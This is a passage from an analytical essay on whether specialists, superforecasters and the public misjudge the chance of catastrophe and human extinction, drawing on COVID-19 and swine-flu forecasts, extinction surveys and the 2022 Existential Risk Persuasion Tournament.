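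The bias also applies only to dangers that grow. It could lower someone's estimate of the harm from an engineered virus, but it wouldn't affect their estimate of the chance of an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.

### Generalist forecasters from January to March 2020

The people in these surveys had no particular practice in forecasting. Generalists on forecasting sites had a good deal of practice, but they also underestimated the early spread of COVID-19. On 28 January 2020, forecasters began answering Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), a question about the World Health Organization's (WHO) count on 20 March. The count was 2,798 when the question opened. The highest available answer was "more than 200,000", which would require cases to double about every eight or nine days. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

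Superforecasters answering the same question on 20 February gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases, and two weeks later they saw no reason to change it, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog*. *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a note the consultancy Eurasia Group sent to clients on 13 March, put the chance at 13%. The superforecasters still gave an 86% chance to a total between 100,000 and 200,000.

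The note shows how even a careful forecast can assume linear growth. WHO had just reported 125,288 cases, about 7,000 more than the day before. Eurasia Group calculated that at this rate the total would reach about 190,000 by 20 March, though it warned that new cases could rise faster. Most cases so far were in China, where the outbreak had nearly stopped, so a forecast based on the world total hid much faster growth elsewhere.

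Journalists disagreed about whether this forecast was a failure. *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) listed it among the superforecasters' successes, because in early February they had expected 100,000 to 200,000 cases and the world reached 200,000 only a day before the deadline. That forecast implied an enormous increase, so they weren't assuming that the outbreak would die out. Their mistake was to be too sure that cases would stay below 200,000. But one surprise is weak evidence against them, since events with a 3% chance should happen about once in 33 times.

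Forecasts on Metaculus, another public site, were lower at first. Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020) opened on 19 January with a scale that stopped at 100,000 infections for the whole year. When it closed on 10 February, users had put 79% of their probability above that limit. A replacement question had a scale that went up to a billion infections. Its median forecast was 331 million when it closed on 28 March, and the final estimate was over a billion.

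Forecasts of deaths changed even more. On 27 January, the Metaculus user Jgalt (2020) asked *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel coronavirus*. A commenter on *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, an early warning posted on a forum for effective altruists, reported that the median forecast rose from about 3,500 deaths to about 10,000 in early February. The final forecast was 2.04 million, and the question resolved at 5.08 million. The 5.08 million must include deaths that no country had recorded as COVID-19, since the reported total for 2020 was under two million. On either count, the median in early February was more than a hundred times too low.

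At around the same time, according to another comment on the post, Metaculus users gave about a 3% chance to more than 100 million deaths, which would have been some twenty times worse than what happened. They thought the outbreak would probably stay small, but they also took an extreme disaster seriously. A low median forecast therefore doesn't imply that people discount the worst outcomes, and the chance of those outcomes is what matters for extinction.

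The forum post put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year above 2%. One reader bet at 10 to 1 that the death toll would stay below 11.6 million. The reader was right to doubt a toll near 50 million, though a global disaster did follow.

Specialists and generalists answered the same question in early May, when both had far better information. The American modelers' median forecast for US deaths in 2020 was 256,000, about 24% too low, and the Metaculus users' was 197,000, about 42% too low. Users of the same forum tried to compare the two groups on other questions that spring, in the comments on *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, which set those forecasts against the ones on Metaculus. The specialists did better in the first direct comparison, and the generalists did better once more results had come in.

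### Planning for swine flu

The United Kingdom had been preparing for a pandemic for years when swine flu, a new strain of H1N1 influenza, appeared in April 2009. Planners assumed that up to 50% of the population could fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those with symptoms could die. In a country of 60 million people, this gives

60 million × 0.50 × 0.025 = 750,000 deaths

A planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) called this combination "relatively unlikely" because it takes the high end of the range for both illness and deaths. If each high-end value had a 10% chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. During the 2009 outbreak, officials gave a lower worst case of 65,000 deaths. By 18 March 2010, the recorded toll was 457.

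The government had commissioned a review by Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales. Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, judged the response "proportionate and effective" and the preparations good value for money. But she observed that officials in an emergency tend to assume the worst case when they lack information. She recommended that ministers choose deliberately between preparing for the worst case and for the most likely outcome, while watching events closely. She thought ministers had expected too much of the modelers, who could not make reliable forecasts until they had better data.

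Newspapers concentrated on the cost. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* described the warnings as "far too pessimistic." Williams (2010) reported in *Public Finance* that about £655 million of the £1.2 billion had been spent on drugs, vaccine contracts and equipment in anticipation of a pandemic.

Comparing 65,000 with 457 makes the pandemic look milder than it was. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* explains that the often-quoted figure of 12,000 seasonal flu deaths a year is estimated from the rise in all deaths during the flu season. Doctors in England and Wales certified only 39 deaths as caused by flu in 2008. Swine flu also killed younger people than seasonal flu does, so each death meant more years of life lost. Still, the toll was far below 65,000 by any method of counting.

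A worst case is also a poor measure of what specialists believed. Officials who plan for 65,000 deaths may think 1,000 more likely, and Hine doesn't give a median forecast to compare with the outcome. Many people still took the figure as a prediction, which the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) attributes to their misreading "reasonable" in "reasonable worst case" as "likely."

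In *COVID-19*, an opinion article on cognitive biases, Lechanoine and Gangi (2020) say that critics accused Western authorities of overreacting in 2009. They contrast Western countries with South Korea and Taiwan, which suffered badly from SARS in 2003 and acted early in 2020. It is plausible that a false alarm weakened preparation, much as earlier false alarms had made people in Poldokhtar distrust flood warnings, but Lechanoine and Gangi offer no data.

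British plans give mixed support to this idea. The 2011 strategy still assumed a worst case in which 50% of people fell ill and 2.5% of those died, so the criticism didn't make officials lower it. Hine had been less certain about paying to prepare for it, since money was short and ministers would have to decide whether to invest enough to cope with 750,000 deaths. The strategy also said that the government did not plan to close borders, stop mass gatherings or restrict public transport in any pandemic. It doesn't link this policy to the complaints about 2009, and planners could have chosen it because they expected a flu virus to spread whatever the government did.

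### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

People study forecasts of COVID-19 because the disaster happened, which may make outsiders seem more prone to underestimating catastrophe than they are. Many other warnings, such as those about swine flu, were followed by smaller disasters than forecast. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci quoted an official American projection of a million Ebola cases by the end of the year, but only about 30,000 people caught the disease, according to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts of the Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Even among the seven "best case" forecasts, four were too high.

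A fair test has to include both warnings that come true and warnings that don't. Suppose specialists warn of 100 severe pandemics and four of them happen. A doubter takes ten warnings seriously, one of which comes true. A worrier takes 60 seriously, including all four that come true.

| | Doubter | Worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Hits: took the warning seriously and the pandemic came | 1 | 4 |
| Misses: dismissed the warning and the pandemic came | 3 | 0 |
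| False alarms: took the warning seriously and nothing came | 9 | 56 |
| Dismissed the warning and nothing came | 87 | 40 |

A researcher who studied only the four pandemics would conclude that the doubter was complacent three times out of four and that the worrier had excellent judgment. Over all 100 warnings, the doubter was right 88 times and the worrier 44. The doubter is also better at telling real dangers from false ones, since 10% of the warnings that alarmed the doubter came true, compared with about 7% for the worrier.

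The doubter doesn't necessarily make better decisions. The worrier prepares for 50 more possible pandemics than the doubter and catches three more real ones. If each preparation cost £1.2 billion, as the British response to swine flu did, the worrier would spend an extra £20 billion for each additional pandemic caught, which is small compared with the cost of COVID-19. Slate Star Codex makes a similar argument about early 2020. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and she urged readers to prepare. Her advice was right even though she misjudged the likelihood, because a 10% chance of a pandemic would have justified it.

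Even in 2020, outsiders' forecasts of deaths were not far below specialists'. The British experts expected 1.5 times as many deaths as laypeople did, and the American modelers expected 1.3 times as many as the Metaculus users did in May. Both groups of specialists also forecast too few deaths, by factors of 2.5 and 1.3. The gap was large only for British infections, at a factor of 16, and laypeople may have misunderstood what that question counted. These are ratios between numbers of people, so they can't be used to correct the odds in a forecast of extinction. But if 2020 is a reason for outsiders to raise their estimates of unprecedented disasters, it is also a reason for specialists to raise theirs, and most of the gap between the two groups would remain.

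## What people say when asked the chance of human extinction

Many people give high figures when asked directly for the chance of human extinction, though they should give low ones if they discount disasters that have never happened. In July 2018, 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, typed in the percentage chance that humanity would die out within 50, 100 and 500 years. They answered the questions in random order and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each one.

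| | Next 50 years | Next 100 years | Next 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Average answer | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Answered 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Answered more than 0% but less than 1% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Answered 1% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Answered 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| Median confidence | 80 | 65 | 57 |

### The yearly risk behind the answers

Running the formula for cumulative risk backwards shows what these answers imply for a single year. If a risk P over n years comes from the same risk every year, then

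yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The median answers work out to a 0.020% chance of extinction a year for the 50-year question, 0.051% for the 100-year question and 0.045% for the 500-year question. The 100-year figure, about 1 in 1,950 a year, is closer to the specialists' 1 in 1,260 in the 2022 tournament than to the superforecasters' 1 in 7,800.

There is also little sign that people ignored the length of the period, as some do when they judge the risk of floods. Someone who believed in a steady risk of 0.05% a year would have answered 2.5%, 4.9% and 22%, and only the first median is far from that. Taken literally, the medians imply a yearly risk of about 0.08% between the 50th and the 100th year, four times the risk before then and twice the risk afterwards. A few people may expect such a dangerous period, but it is more likely that people chose round numbers, since a median of 2% or 3%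 for the first 50 years would remove most of the peak.

However, the participants may have looked more consistent than they were, because each person answered all three questions, and someone who has just said 5% for one century will naturally say more for five. Comparing only each person's first answer would avoid this problem, but the published results combine all the answers.

### Surveys that disagree with one another

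Surveys that used other scales got very different results. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg, who runs online studies of human judgment, asked several samples of Mechanical Turk workers for the chance of human extinction in the next 50 years. He offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million, in another. Each sample had more than 200 people, and the wording was the same. The averages varied much less and were much higher, between 11% and 18%.

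A median can jump like this when the answers fall into two clumps. Suppose half the population would choose 1 in 10 million or less, half would choose 1% or more, and hardly anyone would choose a figure in between. In a sample of 200, the share in the lower clump will often be two or three percentage points above or below half. If that share is 52%, the median is 1 in 10 million, and if it is 48%, the median is 1%. One survey would then seem to show that the public dismisses extinction and another that the public takes it seriously, even though the population's opinion was the same.

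In 2013, Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia how likely humans were to go extinct in the next 100 years. Of these, 24% put the chance at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey. The lowest option was 1 in 100, which they labeled no chance or almost no chance, and they labeled 2 in 10 a slight possibility. Someone who thought extinction slightly possible and chose by the labels would have reported a risk of 20%.

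People asked about extinction from AI alone have sometimes given higher figures than people asked about extinction from any cause. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. The 2018 participants gave a median of 5% for all causes over 100 years, even though AI can't be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined. The two surveys reached different people at different times, so a real change of opinion may explain some of the difference. Many people may also use a figure like 15% to mean "unlikely".

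Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described one such answer in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast about the chance of AI causing human extinction. By Karger's account, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean toward a low figure. Asked whether that meant zero, she said perhaps 15%.

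### The same people and a different question

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States according to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's summaries. Their median estimate was 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

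The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again. This time it first gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails on a coin flip, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn baby will become president of the United States. It asked them to fill in X so that humanity had a "1-in-X" chance of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million.

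The first of these is 750,000 times lower than 5%. That difference is far larger than any bias in the earlier experiments, and it appeared even though nobody had given the participants any new argument or evidence about extinction.

The institute had changed the list of examples and the form of the answer at once, so a researcher would need four groups to separate their effects.

| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
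|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5% | No data |
| Examples of rare events | No data | 1 in 15 million |

Either change could account for the fall. People mostly see percentages used for events that might well happen, such as an election win or rain tomorrow, and "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may therefore write 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other. The examples could also lower the answers on their own, because they go down to 1 in 10 million and people tend to answer near the numbers they are shown.

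Some evidence suggests that the examples affected people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, and that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Those people seem to have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything the researchers could name, so their number depended on the list. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or only trying to say that the risk was very low. Greenberg's work also suggests that the options matter, since one of his samples gave a median of 1 in 10 million when choosing from a list that included very small percentages.

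The "1 in X" form may still have had a separate effect. People were also answering the question for the second time. Some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high, and lowered them to be helpful.

### Why percentages push small risks up

The percentage scale suits events that happen fairly often. All but two of its 101 whole numbers stand for risks above 1 in 100. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in a million can type 0.0001, but few people answer with fractions of a percent. In the 2018 survey, 34% of participants put the chance of extinction in the next 50 years at 0%, 19% put it at 1%, and only 5% gave an answer in between. People who don't want to call extinction impossible will tend to write 1%, which is 10,000 times the 1-in-a-million chance in this example.

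Mistakes also push the average up, because nobody can answer below zero. Suppose 100 people all believe that the chance is 0.1%. Ninety of them say so, and the other ten misread the question and give random answers that average 50%. The average for the whole group is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%

The median is still 0.1%. In the 2018 survey, the average was 8%, and at least three of those eight percentage points came from the 6% of people who answered 50% or more for the next 50 years. Some of them may have answered carelessly and others may have expected humanity to end, but we can't tell which from the average.

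The median isn't safe from distortion either, because of the pull toward the middle of the scale that Harris and Hahn described. Suppose that nine-tenths of each answer comes from the person's belief and one-tenth from the midpoint:

answer = 0.9 × belief + 0.1 × 50%

A person who believes the chance is 1 in a million will say 5.0%, and a person who believes it is 1 in 200 will say 5.45%. Their beliefs differ by a factor of 5,000, but their answers differ by less than half a percentage point. If people answer like this, we can infer almost nothing from a median of 5% except that they believe the chance is small.

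This fits the 1978 finding that people overestimate rare causes of death. A survey that asks in percentages about something far rarer should produce even larger overestimates. Specialists and superforecasters disagree about whether extinction is that rare.

Respondents' confidence doesn't make the percentages more reliable either. Participants in the 2018 survey rated their confidence in the 50-year answer at a median of 80 out of 100, and the most common rating for all three questions was 100. Yet 49 of them wrote, unprompted, that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. A person can type 1% because it looks like the bottom of the scale, then report complete confidence because they are certain that extinction is very unlikely, not that its probability is 1%.

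### Why the other form may push them down

The 1 in 15 million figure doesn't establish what the public really thinks, or that the 5% figure is an accident of the scale. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who advises the organization, has put the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction at about one in a million. Asteroids are one of the few causes of extinction with a physical record to estimate from. If his figure is roughly right, the median answer for all causes together, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, was about one-fifteenth of the risk from asteroids alone.

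The answer also implies that a person is 50 times as likely to be killed by lightning as humanity is to die out by 2100. Some people may believe that. But a list of lightning deaths and presidential births may lead people to rank extinction among events that happen from time to time, and to put it at the bottom because it has never happened. The theory of normalcy bias attributes the same reasoning to people in the path of a disaster. So the follow-up question probably corrected some people who don't know what 1% means, but also encouraged some to treat a lack of precedent as proof of safety.

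Both defenders and critics of the specialists can therefore cite the answers that Williams and her colleagues collected. The public's percentage answers nearly match the specialists', so there is no underestimate to explain. Its "1 in X" answers are 900,000 times lower than the specialists' and, by Ord's figure, too low on any reasonable view. Defenders who cite the "1 in X" answers and critics who cite the percentages both have to explain why the other result should not count.

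The form of the question could also have affected the specialists and superforecasters, since they gave percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, guessed that it affected them less, because specialists mostly had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to converting between forms. That is plausible, but as of Karger's 2024 interview the institute had not tested either group. The gap between the two groups is only a factor of six, so even an effect far smaller than the one on the public could matter if it affected one group more than the other.

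### Which dangers come to mind

People's views about what might cause human extinction seem steadier than their views about how likely it is. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. In 2023, the polling company YouGov had asked people to choose up to three causes from a list. The table compares the results.

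| Cause | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or nuclear weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The order is much the same in both columns, except that climate change and nuclear war swap places. Rethink Priorities counted other weapons of mass destruction with nuclear weapons. Adding mentions of war in general raised the total to 75%, which put war back in first place. Most people in the 2024 survey wrote down three causes, while those in YouGov's seem to have picked about two, so the percentages in the first column would be expected to be higher. Only nuclear weapons and AI have lower percentages there.

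Rethink Priorities suggested that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but not say so because they don't want to look silly. If the first explanation is right, people's estimates of the total risk may be too low, like those of the people who saw the shortened car diagram. But YouGov's list also led some people to choose alien invasion and infertility, which 80,000 Hours considered very unlikely to cause extinction.

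In an American poll of April 2023, where people could choose only one cause, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked below asteroid impact. Even so, the median American in the other survey gave AI a 15% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Anyone who held both opinions would have to give nuclear war more than 15%, and the chance of extinction from one or the other would be at least

1 − 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 28%

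Few people give an answer like this when asked for the total chance of human extinction. The ranking and the percentage can't both accurately describe what the same typical person believes, and the ranking has been more consistent when the questions changed.

### Worry and priorities

A person who sincerely gives AI a 15% chance of killing everyone by 2100 believes they face a very large personal risk. Spread evenly over 75 years, 15% comes to about 0.2% a year, or 10% over the next 50 years. That is ten times the lifetime risk of dying in a car that Slovic and his colleagues calculated for American motorists in the 1970s. We might expect people who believed this to be worried.

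In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 72% worried a little or not at all and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, not only extinction, so worry about extinction was presumably lower still.

In the same poll, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely." YouGov had recently found much more alarm, with 44% calling extinction by AI very or somewhat likely and 46% very or somewhat concerned about it. But YouGov set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that "concerned" might mean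 that people thought extinction was likely, thought it would be terrible, or felt anxious about it.

People who report little worry may still believe their own answers, since those motorists knew that seat belts worked but mostly left them off. People may also worry more about things they can do something about. Rethink Priorities suggested this as a reason that expecting AI to do more harm than good, perhaps through lost jobs, predicted worry better than expecting extinction did.

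The probabilities people gave were somewhat related to their other attitudes. People who thought extinction by AI more likely in the next 50 years tended to worry more about AI and were more likely to support a pause in some kinds of AI research. The link with support for federal regulation was too uncertain to rely on. In the 2018 survey, people who gave extinction a higher chance also wanted the government to give its prevention a higher priority, but the correlation was only about 0.18 for each of the three periods, so stated probability accounted for about 3% of the variation in the priority they wanted.

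The correlation could be weak even if the answers are meaningful. Someone who expects extinction may think that governments can't prevent it, and someone who thinks it very unlikely may still want them to try because the loss would be so great. The median participant rated the priority that the government gives to preventing extinction at 2.5 out of 10 and the priority it should give at 6.2. People might also want the government to give higher priority to education or health, which the survey didn't ask about, so this gap may not show a strong demand for action on extinction in particular.

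People may also believe the danger is higher than they are willing to say. Those embarrassed by an opinion may still attribute it to others. In the April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, while 9% gave this opinion as their own. If respondents were hiding their fears, the direct answers are too low, which would support the claim that outsiders understate the danger. But respondents may simply overestimate how alarmed others are, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which explanation was correct.

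### Answers after the public debate of 2026

Most people who answered these questions in the past had not heard anyone else's estimates. That changed in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely give odds of 10%, 20% or more for an AI catastrophe.

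Someone who now repeats one of these figures to a pollster may have good grounds for it. If AI researchers know more about AI than most people do, their alarm is evidence that should raise other people's estimates. But the person could also be anchoring on a number they recently read. A rise in the public's median estimate after September 2026 would therefore be hard to interpret unless the pollster also asked for a "1 in X" answer or asked people what they had heard.

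People who seek out the debate give far higher estimates than respondents to any of the general surveys. In March 2026, 89 people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* completed surveys before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate after the talk was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded.

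### Whether the answers measure belief

The way a question is put shouldn't change what someone believes about a probability. A person who thinks a coin is fair will say 50% or 1 in 2, whichever the researcher asks for. When the answer to a question falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million because the format has changed and a list of examples has been added, most respondents can't have had a definite number in mind. They probably had a vaguer idea, such as "unlikely," and looked for a number to match.

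This means survey answers, whether 5% or 1 in 15 million, can't show that the public overestimates or underestimates the chance of extinction. Even a stable answer could only be compared with the forecasts of specialists and superforecasters, which are themselves disputed.

The surveys count against one version of the claim about outsiders, in which ordinary people confidently give extinction a tiny probability. Given a percentage scale with no further guidance, about a third wrote zero for the next 50 years, but only a fifth did so for the next century, and more people gave the century a chance of 50% or more than gave it exactly 1%. Any habit of treating the unprecedented as impossible is far from universal, and on this evidence it may not even be typical.

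Karger thinks researchers can find the best form of question by testing different forms on rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment in 2024. In the first few hundred forecasts, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers for unlikely events, though Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris that the result might not hold up. A better form of question would help people who have a belief but can't express it as a small number more than people who had never thought about extinction before the survey. A form that makes people accurate about lightning could also still mislead them about an event that has never happened.

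## Superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 existential risk tournament

A fairer comparison between specialists and outsiders requires people who are used to probabilities and have time to think. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 such people, about half superforecasters and half specialists, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, they forecast the chances of disasters caused by nuclear weapons, pathogens, AI and other hazards, and tried to change one another's minds.

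The idea for the tournament came from Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the first superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that Toby Ord had recently published a table of his own estimates of existential risk, and that some people were claiming to have predicted COVID-19. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of expert opinion and found none. The estimates they did find couldn't be compared because their definitions differed too much. "Risk from AI," for example, could mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

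They and their colleagues spent about six months writing definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, now over 800 million people. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so it could include cases where a few thousand people survived on remote islands. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubted that anything in recorded history would qualify even as a catastrophe, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death killed people over decades.

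### Stages and prizes

The superforecasters had earned their title on questions about topics such as elections, protests and the price of gold. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate for several years. Two analysts sorted applicants for the specialist group by their publications and work history.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters and specialists and revised their answers. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection of 45 questions about nearer events.

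It is difficult to pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had pointed out that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback comes slowly and nobody knows which early events are good proxies for the final outcome. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and survival would provide little evidence about which group had forecast better. The median superforecaster gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100 and the median specialist gave it 94%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 to 1.

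The organizers therefore paid for other things, including persuasive written arguments. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant predicts what the other superforecasters and specialists will forecast and earns more for accurate predictions. The hope is that careful thinking is the best way to guess what other careful people will conclude. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this also forecast near-term events accurately, but nobody knows whether they forecast distant events accurately too.

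People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, who summarized the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the five AI specialists with the best scores gave a median chance of extinction from AI of 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI specialists as a whole. This could suggest that the better judges were less worried, but five people is a very small group. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community that has discussed forecasts for years.

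### The gap by hazard

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the AI and nuclear war rows, the specialists are people who work on that hazard, and only about ten worked on nuclear war.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6.3 |
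| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0 | 1 |

The Forecasting Research Institute described superforecasters and specialists as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Measured in odds, their extinction forecasts differ by nearly the same factor for both risks, so whichever group is wrong is off by about as much on nuclear war as on AI.

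The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, which is evidence against specialists inflating every small probability or superforecasters shrinking every one. Alexander noticed similar agreement elsewhere in the results. The groups gave similar forecasts of global warming, and on a question about natural plagues, for which there are centuries of records, the specialists said 8% and the superforecasters 4%. Their forecasts diverged on global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where nothing comparable has happened.

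Normalcy bias would produce this pattern, because superforecasters who tend to discount unprecedented events would agree with specialists about asteroids but give lower estimates for engineered viruses. Self-selection would produce it too. If worried people are more likely to become specialists, their worry would have little effect on their asteroid estimates, which they can base on the record of past impacts. Whichever group is mistaken, we would expect the error to appear where data are scarce.

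Forecasts were also strongly correlated across hazards, with people who gave high figures for AI tending to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons. These dangers have little in common technically, so the correlation suggests that both groups' forecasts partly reflected a general view of how fragile the world is.

Superforecasters seem to have taken separate dangers into account when estimating the total risk of extinction. Their median chances of extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, and their median for the total, which the organizers asked for separately, was 1%. They allowed more for unlisted causes than the students who saw the shortened car diagram. A tendency to choose round percentages may explain some of the gap between 0.47% and 1%, and medians don't have to add up exactly.

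The groups also disagreed about when the danger would come. Hadshar gives their forecasts of extinction from AI for three dates.

| Extinction from AI by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio of odds | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The ratio of specialists' risk estimates to superforecasters' falls as the period gets longer. Superforecasters put more than nine-tenths of the risk they saw this century after 2050, while specialists put a little under two-thirds of theirs there. This is partly because superforecasters expected advanced AI later, with a median of 2060 compared with 2046 for the specialists.

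The superforecasters and specialists disagreed about how likely advanced AI was to kill everyone, as well as about when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk on the assumption that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The specialists' rose from 2% to 6%, still about six times the superforecasters'.

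Even among practiced forecasters, not all outsiders gave low estimates. Alexander found that Metaculus users put the chance of a similarly defined global catastrophe at 30% in the summer of 2022, compared with 9% for the superforecasters and 20% for the specialists. He suggested that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

### Four months of argument

If each side had treated the other as equally well informed, they would have met somewhere in between. Averaging the two groups' odds of extinction on a ratio scale, for example, gives

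√(1/99 × 6/94) ≈ 0.025

or a chance of about 2.5%. Nothing like this happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

Participants described a debate that gave them little chance to engage with each other's arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and he found that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Another participant waited more than a week for replies, had forgotten the details by the time they came, and knew teammates mostly as anonymous usernames.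 Specialists were more likely than superforecasters to drop out.

The hype argument resembles the distrust that false alarms caused in Poldokhtar. Forecasters had seen 75 years of exaggerated claims about AI, and McCluskey admitted that in 2022 he could articulate little evidence that this time was different.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes the stalemate to confirmation bias. People who weighed the evidence evenly should have moved toward one another, but people who look for evidence that supports what they already think would stay put, especially on questions that won't be resolved in their lifetimes. The paper reports signs of this among the people most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and who overestimated how worried everyone else was. The explanation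 also applies to skeptics, whose forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades either.

### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with results on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It counts 172 questions in all, presumably because many of the original 59 asked about several dates.

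Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on competition mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension of long passages (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

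| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
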